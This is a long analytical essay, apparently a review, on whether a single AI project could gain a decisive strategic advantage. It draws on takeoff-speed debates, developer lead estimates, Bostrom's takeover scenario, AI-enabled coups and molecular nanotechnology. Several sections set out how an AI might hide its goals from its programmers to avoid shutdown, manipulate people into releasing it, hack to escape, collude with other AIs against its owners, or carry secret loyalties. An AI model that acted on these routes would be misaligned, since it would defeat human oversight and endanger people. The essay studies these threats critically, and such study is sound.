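Withholding a model protects it from copying but gives up the revenue from selling it. Paul Christiano argued in a 2019 exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, that companies sell their technology because the revenue pays for more research. A company that refused to sell, he said, would have less money than its competitors and would fall behind them in computing power. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without handing it over, as Google does with its search algorithms.

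AI companies already sell access to models that run on their own computers. A company could sell access to one model while using a better one for internal research, which would bring in income and preserve most of its secrecy. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest against a project that sells nothing.

A company with more computing power can also run more experiments and more AI researchers, so it may improve faster than a follower with equally good ideas. Its lead would then grow over time. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and improves fourfold a year while the follower improves threefold. After two years, the leader is about 2.6 times ahead, and the follower needs more than ten months to reach the level the leader has by then. The lead would grow in the same way if the leader's research were faster because it had better AI researchers rather than more chips.

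Bostrom also thinks a follower can fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's work, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider ahead. A lagging project might not understand the leader's latest methods, or might lack the hardware to use them. He adds that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. That would reduce leaks only if the AI really were loyal and had replaced most of the people in the project.

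### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local growth

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could pull away from its rivals in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected growth to be local. He thought one project, perhaps quite a small one, could discover how to build an AI that improved itself too fast for the rest of the world to keep up. Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy, with many groups improving different parts of AI and trading the results.

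They disagreed partly about whether any single discovery could matter so much. Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, wrote in a passage Grace quotes that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, success came from getting many details right. If so, a newcomer with one brilliant idea would still lack the details that everyone else had accumulated.

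They also disagreed about trade. Hanson thought that projects that shared components and knowledge would outperform one that worked alone. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would find it hard to share knowledge, because their internal workings might have little in common. An AI that could rewrite itself might then gain more from its own efforts than from trade.

Hanson's picture fits the years since then better in some respects. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies around the world adopted it. The leading projects are huge organisations with enormous computing costs, not small, isolated teams. But the transformer is also an architecture that made a large difference. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, but language models picked up far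 more knowledge by learning from text.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains. That now looks less likely, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But his economic argument depends on AI developers continuing to benefit from each other's work, not on uploads. Yudkowsky's main claim was about a stage when they might no longer benefit in this way, so evidence from before that stage can't settle the disagreement.

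### Christiano's case for a crowded field

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument. In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published in 2014, he pointed out that a small group with better technology will do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

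That would give the team the output of a $10 trillion organisation, about an eighth of the world economy at the time. One participant objected that a project could win with much less, for instance if it had to overcome only the world's armies. The productivity gain required in Christiano's example has also fallen as AI companies have grown. A company that spent $50 billion a year would need to become only 200 times more productive to reach the same output.

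Christiano accepted that a small company could suddenly become important if the world had badly undervalued its assets. If AI research capacity abruptly became far more valuable than everything else, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. This could happen only if the change took the world by surprise. He thought it not too likely, and believed that clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely.

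Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. By the time the leading project built the most powerful system, its rivals would therefore have systems nearly as good.

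Christiano thought that a powerful enough AI could almost certainly have gained a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in the world of 2018. But he expected it to face governments and companies that already had strong AI of their own. To gain a decisive advantage over them, it would have to be far better than its immediate predecessors, not just far better than people.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception Christiano acknowledges. There was no slightly worse atomic bomb that had almost the same effect on war. Another possible exception is human evolution. Chimpanzees are closely related to people, but they have nothing like a slightly smaller version of civilization. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, while AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

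AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require output to grow by about 19 per cent a year for four years. At its usual growth rate of around 3 per cent, output takes more than 20 years to double. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

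World output did not come close to doubling in the four years before late 2026. If AI became overwhelmingly powerful within the 6 to 12 months that Christiano now considers possible, it would do so without the economic warning he described in 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he had always allowed for this, putting the probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about a third.

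Christiano's claim that rivals will have similar systems could be right even if his prediction about growth is wrong, because companies can develop strong AI in parallel long before the rest of the economy has learned how to use it. Kokotajlo has argued that AI could put the future beyond human control before world economic growth speeds up at all. The lack of an economic boom therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that one project has no close rivals.

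### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could get a decisive lead even if Christiano was right about the takeoff. For the sake of argument, he assumed a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, shared among many projects but 10 to 100 times faster.

He thought that a major power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, and suggested that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten all the countries of 1910 together. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. One company might keep its lead for a few years, since it could guard its secrets much more easily than a national economy could.

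The historical example is shaky. One reader objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the Europe of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough. Kokotajlo himself found a more basic mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained by January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 50 ideas a year, so the company has a two-year lead. If the rivals start to discover ideas ten times faster, its 100 ideas give it a lead of only ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

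Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Now suppose 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, which represents discoveries that everyone can use. The leading car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

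The same distinction applies to the figures for a four-month lag, which hold only if the second project always stays four months behind, as it would if neither project learned from the other. If all new progress were shared, the leader's advantage would stay at 1.4 times however fast progress became. When efficiency is growing tenfold a month, a 1.4-fold advantage is a lag of only about five days.

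Kokotajlo concluded that a company that produces only a small fraction of general progress would find it extremely hard to keep its lead. Staying three years ahead through a tenfold acceleration would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. In the discussion below his review, he wrote that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

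He still thought a decisive lead was possible. A single corporation would probably get one, he thought, if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also noted that Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller organisation could do so. A government might therefore get a decisive lead by combining several companies' projects, even if none of the companies could have got one alone.

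Leaks may also fail to keep up with research. One reader suggested that spying and job changes depend on people, so they might not become ten times faster just because AI research did. Ideas would then build up inside the leading project faster than they leaked out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough to outweigh the effect he had missed. On balance, he still thought a decisive lead was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

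### The gaps between developers in 2026

The gaps between AI developers are currently small. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The gaps among the leaders are even smaller. The median lead at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has lasted about seven weeks.

With lags like these, a project could finish its takeoff before the next project started only if takeoff lasted less than a few months. The economic models suggest a slower takeoff, so several companies would probably be taking off at the same time, at least at first.

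But a small lag gives the leader a larger advantage as progress accelerates. In the same model with an r of 1.5, a seven-week lag gives the leader a 1.2-fold advantage at the start. If the lag stays the same, the advantage is about threefold when progress is ten times faster and about 200-fold when it is 100 times faster. A company could lose and regain first place every few months for years, then happen to be ahead when progress became fast enough for the lead to matter.

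The lag could grow if the leading companies became more secretive. Open models are only four months behind partly because their developers can read published research and learn from the outputs of closed models, and they could lose access to both. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected something like this.

Epoch's figures are also based on models that outsiders can test. Suppose one company finishes a model in January but doesn't release it until August, while its rival finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in September. The public sees a lag of one month, but the real lag is five months. If the follower waits longer than the leader to release its model, the real lag is smaller than the public one.

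The index measures general capability, but a takeoff would depend on how good a company's models are at AI research. Two companies could have almost the same score while one had much better research agents or many more chips to run them on.

METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but whether it would pull away depends on how fast its rivals are improving. If a rival were still progressing at the old rate, Anthropic would gain a year on it every year, and a seven-week lead would quickly grow. If its rivals had sped up by the same amount through their own work, the lead would stay at seven weeks. METR examined only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for the other companies.

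## How a lead could become control of the world

A company with a large lead over its rivals would own the world's best AI, but governments would still control the armies, courts and electricity supply. To form a singleton, the company would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could ease foreign fears about its AI, uses a stricter definition. The holder must be able to get its way through every form of power and stay in that position indefinitely. A country that could win any war this year but expected its rivals to catch up next year would meet this definition only if it used the year to stop them.

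### Why a lead in AI isn't enough

An AI could do more useful work than all of humanity without ruling anyone. Grace points out that its copies might work for different owners. If a company rents copies to thousands of businesses and dozens of governments, the copies will follow competing instructions, and the AI won't act as a single party in a conflict. New technologies usually spread this way.

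Christiano argued that rivals only slightly behind the leader might also be able to resist it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar argument. It cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

Resources don't guarantee a lasting lead either. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that these advantages have not produced a lasting gap in capability.

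That evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control, and calls them cognitive superpowers.

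| Superpower | How an AI could use it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | To make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | To reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | To win support, influence decisions and persuade people to release it |
| Hacking | To steal computing power, money and infrastructure, or to escape |
| Technology research | To develop weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
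| Economic productivity | To earn the money for everything else |

According to *Superintelligence 8*, the next discussion in Grace's series, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, which is much harder than beating the best human. A 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. Those systems still lack Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation, because campaigners, advertisers and governments can use persuasive AI too.

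Taking control also gets harder as everyone else's AI improves. A system that could break through every computer defence of 2026 might fail a year later against defenders whose AI is almost as good.

Intelligence amplification is the most important of the six superpowers because an AI could use it to acquire the others. An AI that was brilliant at AI research but had very poor social skills could design a version of itself with better ones. An AI that lacked intelligence amplification might also use another superpower to make up for it. For example, if it was exceptionally good at making money, it could hire people to improve it.

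Some skills may be much slower to learn than others. One participant in Grace's 2014 discussion argued that there are few shortcuts to learning how to influence people, having looked up 155 government leaders from five countries and found that they first took office at an average age of 54. Someone replied that this shows what usually happens rather than what people are capable of. William Pitt the Younger, who was on the list, became British prime minister at 24. Unlike a politician, an AI could also learn from conversations with millions of people at once.

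An AI with only one or two superpowers might alarm people before it acquired the rest. The same participant imagined a hedge fund whose AI was superhuman at hacking, trading and understanding business documents. Other traders would notice its profits immediately, and investigators would look for insider trading. In the later discussion, one person worried that a trading AI might gain trillions of dollars. Another thought governments would close the stock markets permanently rather than let one trader become so dominant.

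Both replies assume that the AI would keep the money where regulators could reach it. But they also show why an AI may need more than one of the skills on Bostrom's list. An AI that is good at getting rich also needs strategic and political skill to stay rich once others want to stop it.

### The takeover in four phases

Bostrom's scenario begins with a seed AI, an early system that can improve itself.

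1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build the seed AI and improve it. It becomes more and more useful in that work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI passes the crossover and goes through an intelligence explosion, perhaps gaining any superpowers it lacked.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI develops a robust long-term plan. It may hide its goals from its programmers so that they don't shut it down.
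4. **Overt implementation.** The AI has become too strong to need secrecy and pursues its goals openly. It might start by killing people to remove any opposition.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably get its way, at least if it had no intellectual peers and people had not put effective safety measures in place beforehand. He doesn't claim to know what methods it would use.

The scenario depends heavily on the AI becoming superintelligent before it needs to resist anyone. If its intelligence took years to develop, it would have to prepare while people could still stop it and other companies were building systems nearly as capable. A misaligned AI might then do better to wait, or might never get a good opportunity.

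### Whether more intelligence would bring more power

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom starts from the observation that people dominate other animals because of a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence's relationship with people to that of a human with a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants are much more intelligent than mice but don't control how mice live.

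Other participants suggested, much as Chollet did, that human power comes mainly from culture. Another replied that Stone Age humans spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did, so human brains were a great advantage even before writing, farming or machines.

Davis is right that more intelligence doesn't reliably bring more power. One brilliant machine with no helpers and no way to act in the physical world might achieve very little. But his argument is weaker against millions of AIs that can copy what they learn to one another, because they would have an advantage in both intelligence and culture.

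### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are popular examples of a small group defeating a huge society. One participant in Grace's discussion said that in each case, a few hundred men with better technology conquered an empire without resupply or reinforcement. The participant argued that this was not a fluke because it happened at least twice.

Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs with far more men than he brought. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500, and the next year he took over most of a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs still drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, killing many of his men. He captured the city in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of its people, including their ruler.

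Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 170 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and Pizarro recruited allies among the Incas' enemies.

Two successes also don't rule out luck, because we tend to remember the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés took over, later led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

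Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the Spanish had local help but thought this strengthened the comparison, since an AI would have human help too. An AI takeover might look like a third world war between groups of people, in which the AI advises one side or manipulates events in the background and somehow ends up in charge.

Better technology wasn't enough for Cortés in 1520, and the best lesson to draw from the conquests is that a small force can win by exploiting existing divisions. An AI could find similar divisions today. It couldn't count on an accidental epidemic like the one that weakened the Aztecs, though it might create one. Governments have also had far more time to learn about AI than the Aztecs had to learn about the Spanish.

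### How productive a project would have to be

Diego Caleiro, the participant who thought Christiano's 10,000-fold requirement was too strong, also argued that a project could eventually dominate the world without producing much if it stole wealth faster than the economy created it.

Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase in productivity would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI was better suited to productive work than to war, which requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He considered a government much more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

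Caleiro then described ways to steal that don't require an army. An AI could impersonate a company wherever it exists as data, such as in its signatures, bank accounts and website. The AI could also stop its opponents from working together. He compared this with the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls some of the police and disrupts cooperation among the rest.

The gap is smaller for today's largest AI companies. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, 54 times the budget of a company that spends $50 billion a year. This is only a rough comparison of resources, because producing 54 times as much software wouldn't give a company military hardware.

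Christiano expected the world to be better prepared for a conflict with AI by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Rendall and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the world is better prepared. The superpowers spent decades developing strategies and procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war, but they still have nothing equivalent for AI more advanced than people.

### Why an AI might use an advantage that people wouldn't

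Someone with the power to take over the world may have no reason to do it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage, partly because it might be more willing to take risks.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, uses the example of a 50-50 bet to double everything one owns or lose it all. Most people would refuse, because losing everything would hurt them much more than doubling their wealth would help. A government that is content with its own territory has even less reason to risk it for a chance at more.

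An AI might value additional resources equally, however many it already has. Suppose it wants to make as many copies of some object as possible, and values the second million as much as the first. If it controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, it should bet all of them on any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of gaining the rest, even though people would consider that reckless.

The argument fails if an AI has what Bostrom calls a bounded utility function, meaning that its satisfaction can't rise above some maximum. An AI that can get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small factory has little to gain from conquering the world. Bostrom lists bounded utility among the reasons an agent might not use a decisive advantage, along with confusion, uncertainty, coordination problems and the drawbacks of a takeover.

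Human groups also have to worry about betrayal. If 60 members of a 100-person group can seize power from the other 40, then 31 of the 60 can later seize it from the remaining 29. Anyone invited to join the plot has to consider whether they would be among those 29. Bostrom expects a single AI to avoid this problem, because it wouldn't have factions with different aims.

The last difference is that moral objections might do less to prevent a takeover. Many people who would never support a nuclear attack might accept a takeover that disarmed every country without killing anyone. An AI might also have no moral objection to killing people, unless its developers had successfully given it one.

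Even an AI with unselfish goals might try to form a singleton. A participant in Grace's discussion complained that Bostrom's theory assumes an egoistic AI. Another replied that an AI devoted to others' welfare might also want ultimate control, for instance to prevent murder or torture everywhere.

These arguments apply to certain kinds of AI, and they don't establish which kind developers will build. An AI could be cautious, have goals that are easy to satisfy, or consist of copies that disagree. Many researchers argue that power, resources and survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal. But Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded, according to Rendall and colleagues, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

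### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had nuclear weapons, some people urged it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build their own. They included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Bostrom thinks caution, politics and morality kept the United States from using its advantage to create a singleton.

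But it isn't clear that the United States could have succeeded. It had only about ten atomic bombs in mid-1946. One participant in Grace's discussion noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from the German invasion of 1941 despite losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity. The loss of a few cities might not have crippled it, and Stalin might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe. Another participant thought the United States would have found it very hard to keep control even if it had won.

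By 1949 the United States had around 200 atomic bombs, so its position was stronger near the end of its nuclear monopoly, but it still had no way to occupy the Soviet Union without heavy losses. Since the United States may never have had a decisive strategic advantage, the monopoly is weak evidence about whether people would use one. It is better evidence that a large lead in a single revolutionary weapon may be less useful than it looks.

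The United States also tried to turn its lead into an international agreement. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Permanent members of the Security Council could not have vetoed punishments for breaking the rules. If the plan had worked, the agency would have had some of the powers of a singleton.

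The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It had few allies on the Security Council and would have given up its only protection from being outvoted. The United States also wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.

A leading AI project might offer its rivals a similar deal, in which they give up their own systems for a share of the benefits. The rivals would have the same reasons for distrust, and might also wonder whether the AI would keep its side of the bargain. But if the AI was powerful enough to stop their projects anyway, they might have to accept, whereas the Soviet Union could refuse partly because it was on its way to building its own bomb.

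### Rivals who strike first

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking such an advantage. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and one that keeps control endangers its rivals, so the rivals have a motive to sabotage the project either way. They could secretly interfere with training runs or physically damage the data centres.

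Whether the threat works depends on timing. Early on, rivals might not believe the leading project is dangerous enough to justify an attack. Later, the project might have better defences or hidden copies of its AI, and it might even attack first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a project with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development while building up its own economic and military strength.

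Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would start a war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's project, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either attacking the other to stop what looks like harmless research.

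But governments sometimes take enormous risks to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was obviously going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

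A pre-emptive attack by rivals could stop a singleton that takes years to form, but not one that forms before they realise what is happening. A failed attack could also convince the leading country to take power while it still can.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit on power

Even a country with much better AI might not be able to conquer another that could destroy its cities in return. That threat depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Rodriguez that AI can't give a country total geopolitical dominance while its opponents have this ability. The political scientist James Fearon also thinks advanced AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and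 International Security* (2025). He worries more that AI could damage social cohesion or help other groups get weapons of mass destruction.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could change this. AI might help a country find and destroy enemy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. In a related essay, Pimpale writes that a country would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage.

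Destroying every enemy nuclear weapon at once would be very difficult. Suppose an enemy has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent for each submarine, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A single surviving submarine can carry dozens of nuclear warheads, so even then the attacker would face a one-in-ten risk of losing many cities.

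Treating the ten submarines as independent favours the defender, because if they shared a communications system, one flaw might disable them all. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can judge this, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A country that feared losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, might also be quicker to launch in a crisis.

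Nuclear weapons can't stop every kind of takeover. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion, but not for a foreign company selling better products or persuading its voters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether a project could gain control through propaganda and manipulation, or by using AI workers to build a huge economic advantage. Either route would probably be slower than a military attack, so other countries would have more time to respond, but they might never have an obvious reason to use their nuclear weapons.

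### Several AIs of similar strength

Another AI of similar ability could be a better obstacle than any human army. It would think just as quickly and could look for attacks that people would miss. AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in a 2007 talk that AIs might live under a shared constitution and monitor one another. Each would have an interest in stopping any other that broke the law.

Rivalry between AIs protects against a singleton in the short term, but the protection may not be permanent. It works only if the AIs don't join forces against the people they are supposed to protect. Many copies of one model, or models that companies trained in similar ways, might have more in common with each other than with their owners. A balance between AIs could also end if one improved much faster than the rest.

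### Rule by an AI or through one

Bostrom's four phases describe an AI that takes power for itself. A group of people could also rule the world through an AI that does what they want.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how people might use obedient AI to seize power. People who seize power normally need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI replaces enough of these soldiers and officials, the people seizing power no longer need their consent.

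Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could make coups easier:

- **Loyal replacements.** A head of state or company could fill the armed forces and government with AI systems that obey one person rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models. Those models might help to train their successors and pass the loyalty on.
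- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons while everyone else has to make do with weaker systems.

Taking over a powerful country from within requires less than a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. A group that already has influence there might have to defeat only that country's courts, police and army, and foreign nuclear weapons wouldn't help the people it overthrew. To form a singleton, the group would still have to overcome other governments.

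Obedient AI would also reduce the problem of factions. Thirty people who each command thousands of AI workers still have to trust one another, but a single person could command all the workers without needing partners. If AI lets the group become very small, Bostrom's argument that human groups are too divided to use a decisive advantage is weaker.

It might be hard to tell whether a person or the AI was in charge. An AI could appear to serve a dictator while steering the dictator's decisions, or it could obey until the coup was over and then stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that advanced AI will probably have its own goals, so using it to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. The difference may not matter much to rivals. IAPS points out that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China, which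 would be no better for China than American domination.

### What would keep a singleton in place

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, insiders rebel or foreigners win a war. A singleton would face no foreign powers, and an AI ruler wouldn't grow old. Bostrom suggested in his 2005 note that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. Reliable lie detection would make a conspiracy much harder to organise, but widespread encryption could make it easier.

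New AIs could also threaten the ruling AI. One participant in Grace's 2014 discussion argued that it would be impossible to stop every one, since a modest AI could hide in some niche for tens of thousands of years. Another replied that the ruling AI would only need to notice when one became too powerful, not find them all. It could also own most of the computers and ration everyone else's computing power.

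Staying in power might require much less ability than gaining it, because the hard part would be removing opponents. Bostrom describes a "wise singleton", one that is patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he thinks a wise singleton with only human-level intelligence could eventually spread through much of the reachable universe.

A singleton could still break up from within. If it kept improving itself, it would have to make sure every new version shared its goals, since a small error could carry over into all later versions. If it consisted of several AIs that took turns using the same resources, each would also have a reason to take more than its share.

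A singleton would find it harder to keep control if it expanded beyond the solar system. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so the singleton would wait over eight years for an answer to any order it sent there. It would have to rely on distant AIs that could act for years before it knew what they had done.

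## What molecular nanotechnology would add

A singleton AI would at first depend on people to mine metals, run power stations and make chips. If they all died or stopped work, its computers would soon fail. To manage without people, it would need its own way of making things, preferably one that started small, grew quickly and used materials found almost anywhere.

Molecular nanotechnology would meet all of these requirements if it worked as its supporters propose, which is why it often comes up in arguments about AI takeover. In 2005, Bostrom named it alongside AI as a possible source of a decisive lead, citing the engineer K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In his note, either technology might be enough on its own. In later versions of the argument, AI usually comes first and then invents the nanotechnology.

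### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing chemicals and relying on random motion to bring them together. Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold reactive molecules and press them against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis. An assembler is a machine that would follow instructions to build things this way.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's 1986 description of an assembler. It looks like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, and contains around a million atoms and up to 10,000 moving parts. A device behind the box reads a molecular tape, much as early computers read punched paper tape, and the pattern on the tape controls the arm.

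Drexler expected an assembler's arm to move extremely fast because it would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm. Moving it a million times a second would be like a person moving an arm once a minute. With the right tape, raw materials and energy, an assembler could build another assembler and copy the tape for it.

### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying machine, with several arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he assumed a billion. Placing a million atoms a second, such a machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

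Ten hours is long enough for 36 rounds of copying. Starting from one machine, if every machine copied itself in each round, the number would double each time and reach 2^36, or about 69 billion.

If they were made mostly of carbon, 69 billion of these machines would together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. After about eight more hours of copying themselves, they would weigh a ton.

Drexler's multiplication is correct, but his calculation doesn't limit the supply of materials and energy, which he says his machines would need. By the same reasoning, the descendants of a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but in practice they run out of food.

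His first replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals. By the time the machines weigh a ton, they need another ton of chemicals within 17 minutes, in the right places and free of anything that would jam them. The computer scientist Nick Szabo points out that even bacteria aren't self-sufficient, because they depend on other organisms for food. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. If a machine that can use any raw material has to copy itself slowly, an AI couldn't have both the speed and the independence that make nanotechnology useful in the takeover argument.

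Energy could be just as hard to supply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* estimates that bacteria use about 48 million joules to produce each kilogram of new bacteria. At that rate, a ton of machines would need 48 megawatts to double in 1,000 seconds. Another 20 doublings would take less than six hours and produce a million tons of machines, which would need more than twice as much power as humanity uses today. The most efficient process in the book would need only about 100,000 joules per kilogram, roughly 500 times less, which would postpone the problem by nine doublings, or two and a half hours.

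The machines would also have to get rid of heat. If half of the bacterium's energy became heat, a ton of machines would produce enough to heat a ton of water from room temperature to boiling in about 15 seconds. A single bacterium easily loses its heat to the water around it, but machines packed together would overheat unless they spread out or copied themselves more slowly.

Finally, the machines would make errors. The table below uses three error rates that Freitas and Merkle report from Drexler's work, and assumes one operation for each of a billion atoms.

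| Errors per operation | Average errors in each copy | Copies with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |

Some errors would be harmless, so a machine with ten of them might still work. Drexler also suggested the highest of these rates for a smaller assembler with about 20 million atoms, and at that rate roughly four out of five copies would be perfect. Replication could therefore continue despite a modest number of errors, but machines that made many more would stop multiplying.

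### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Since the fingers would be made of atoms themselves, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

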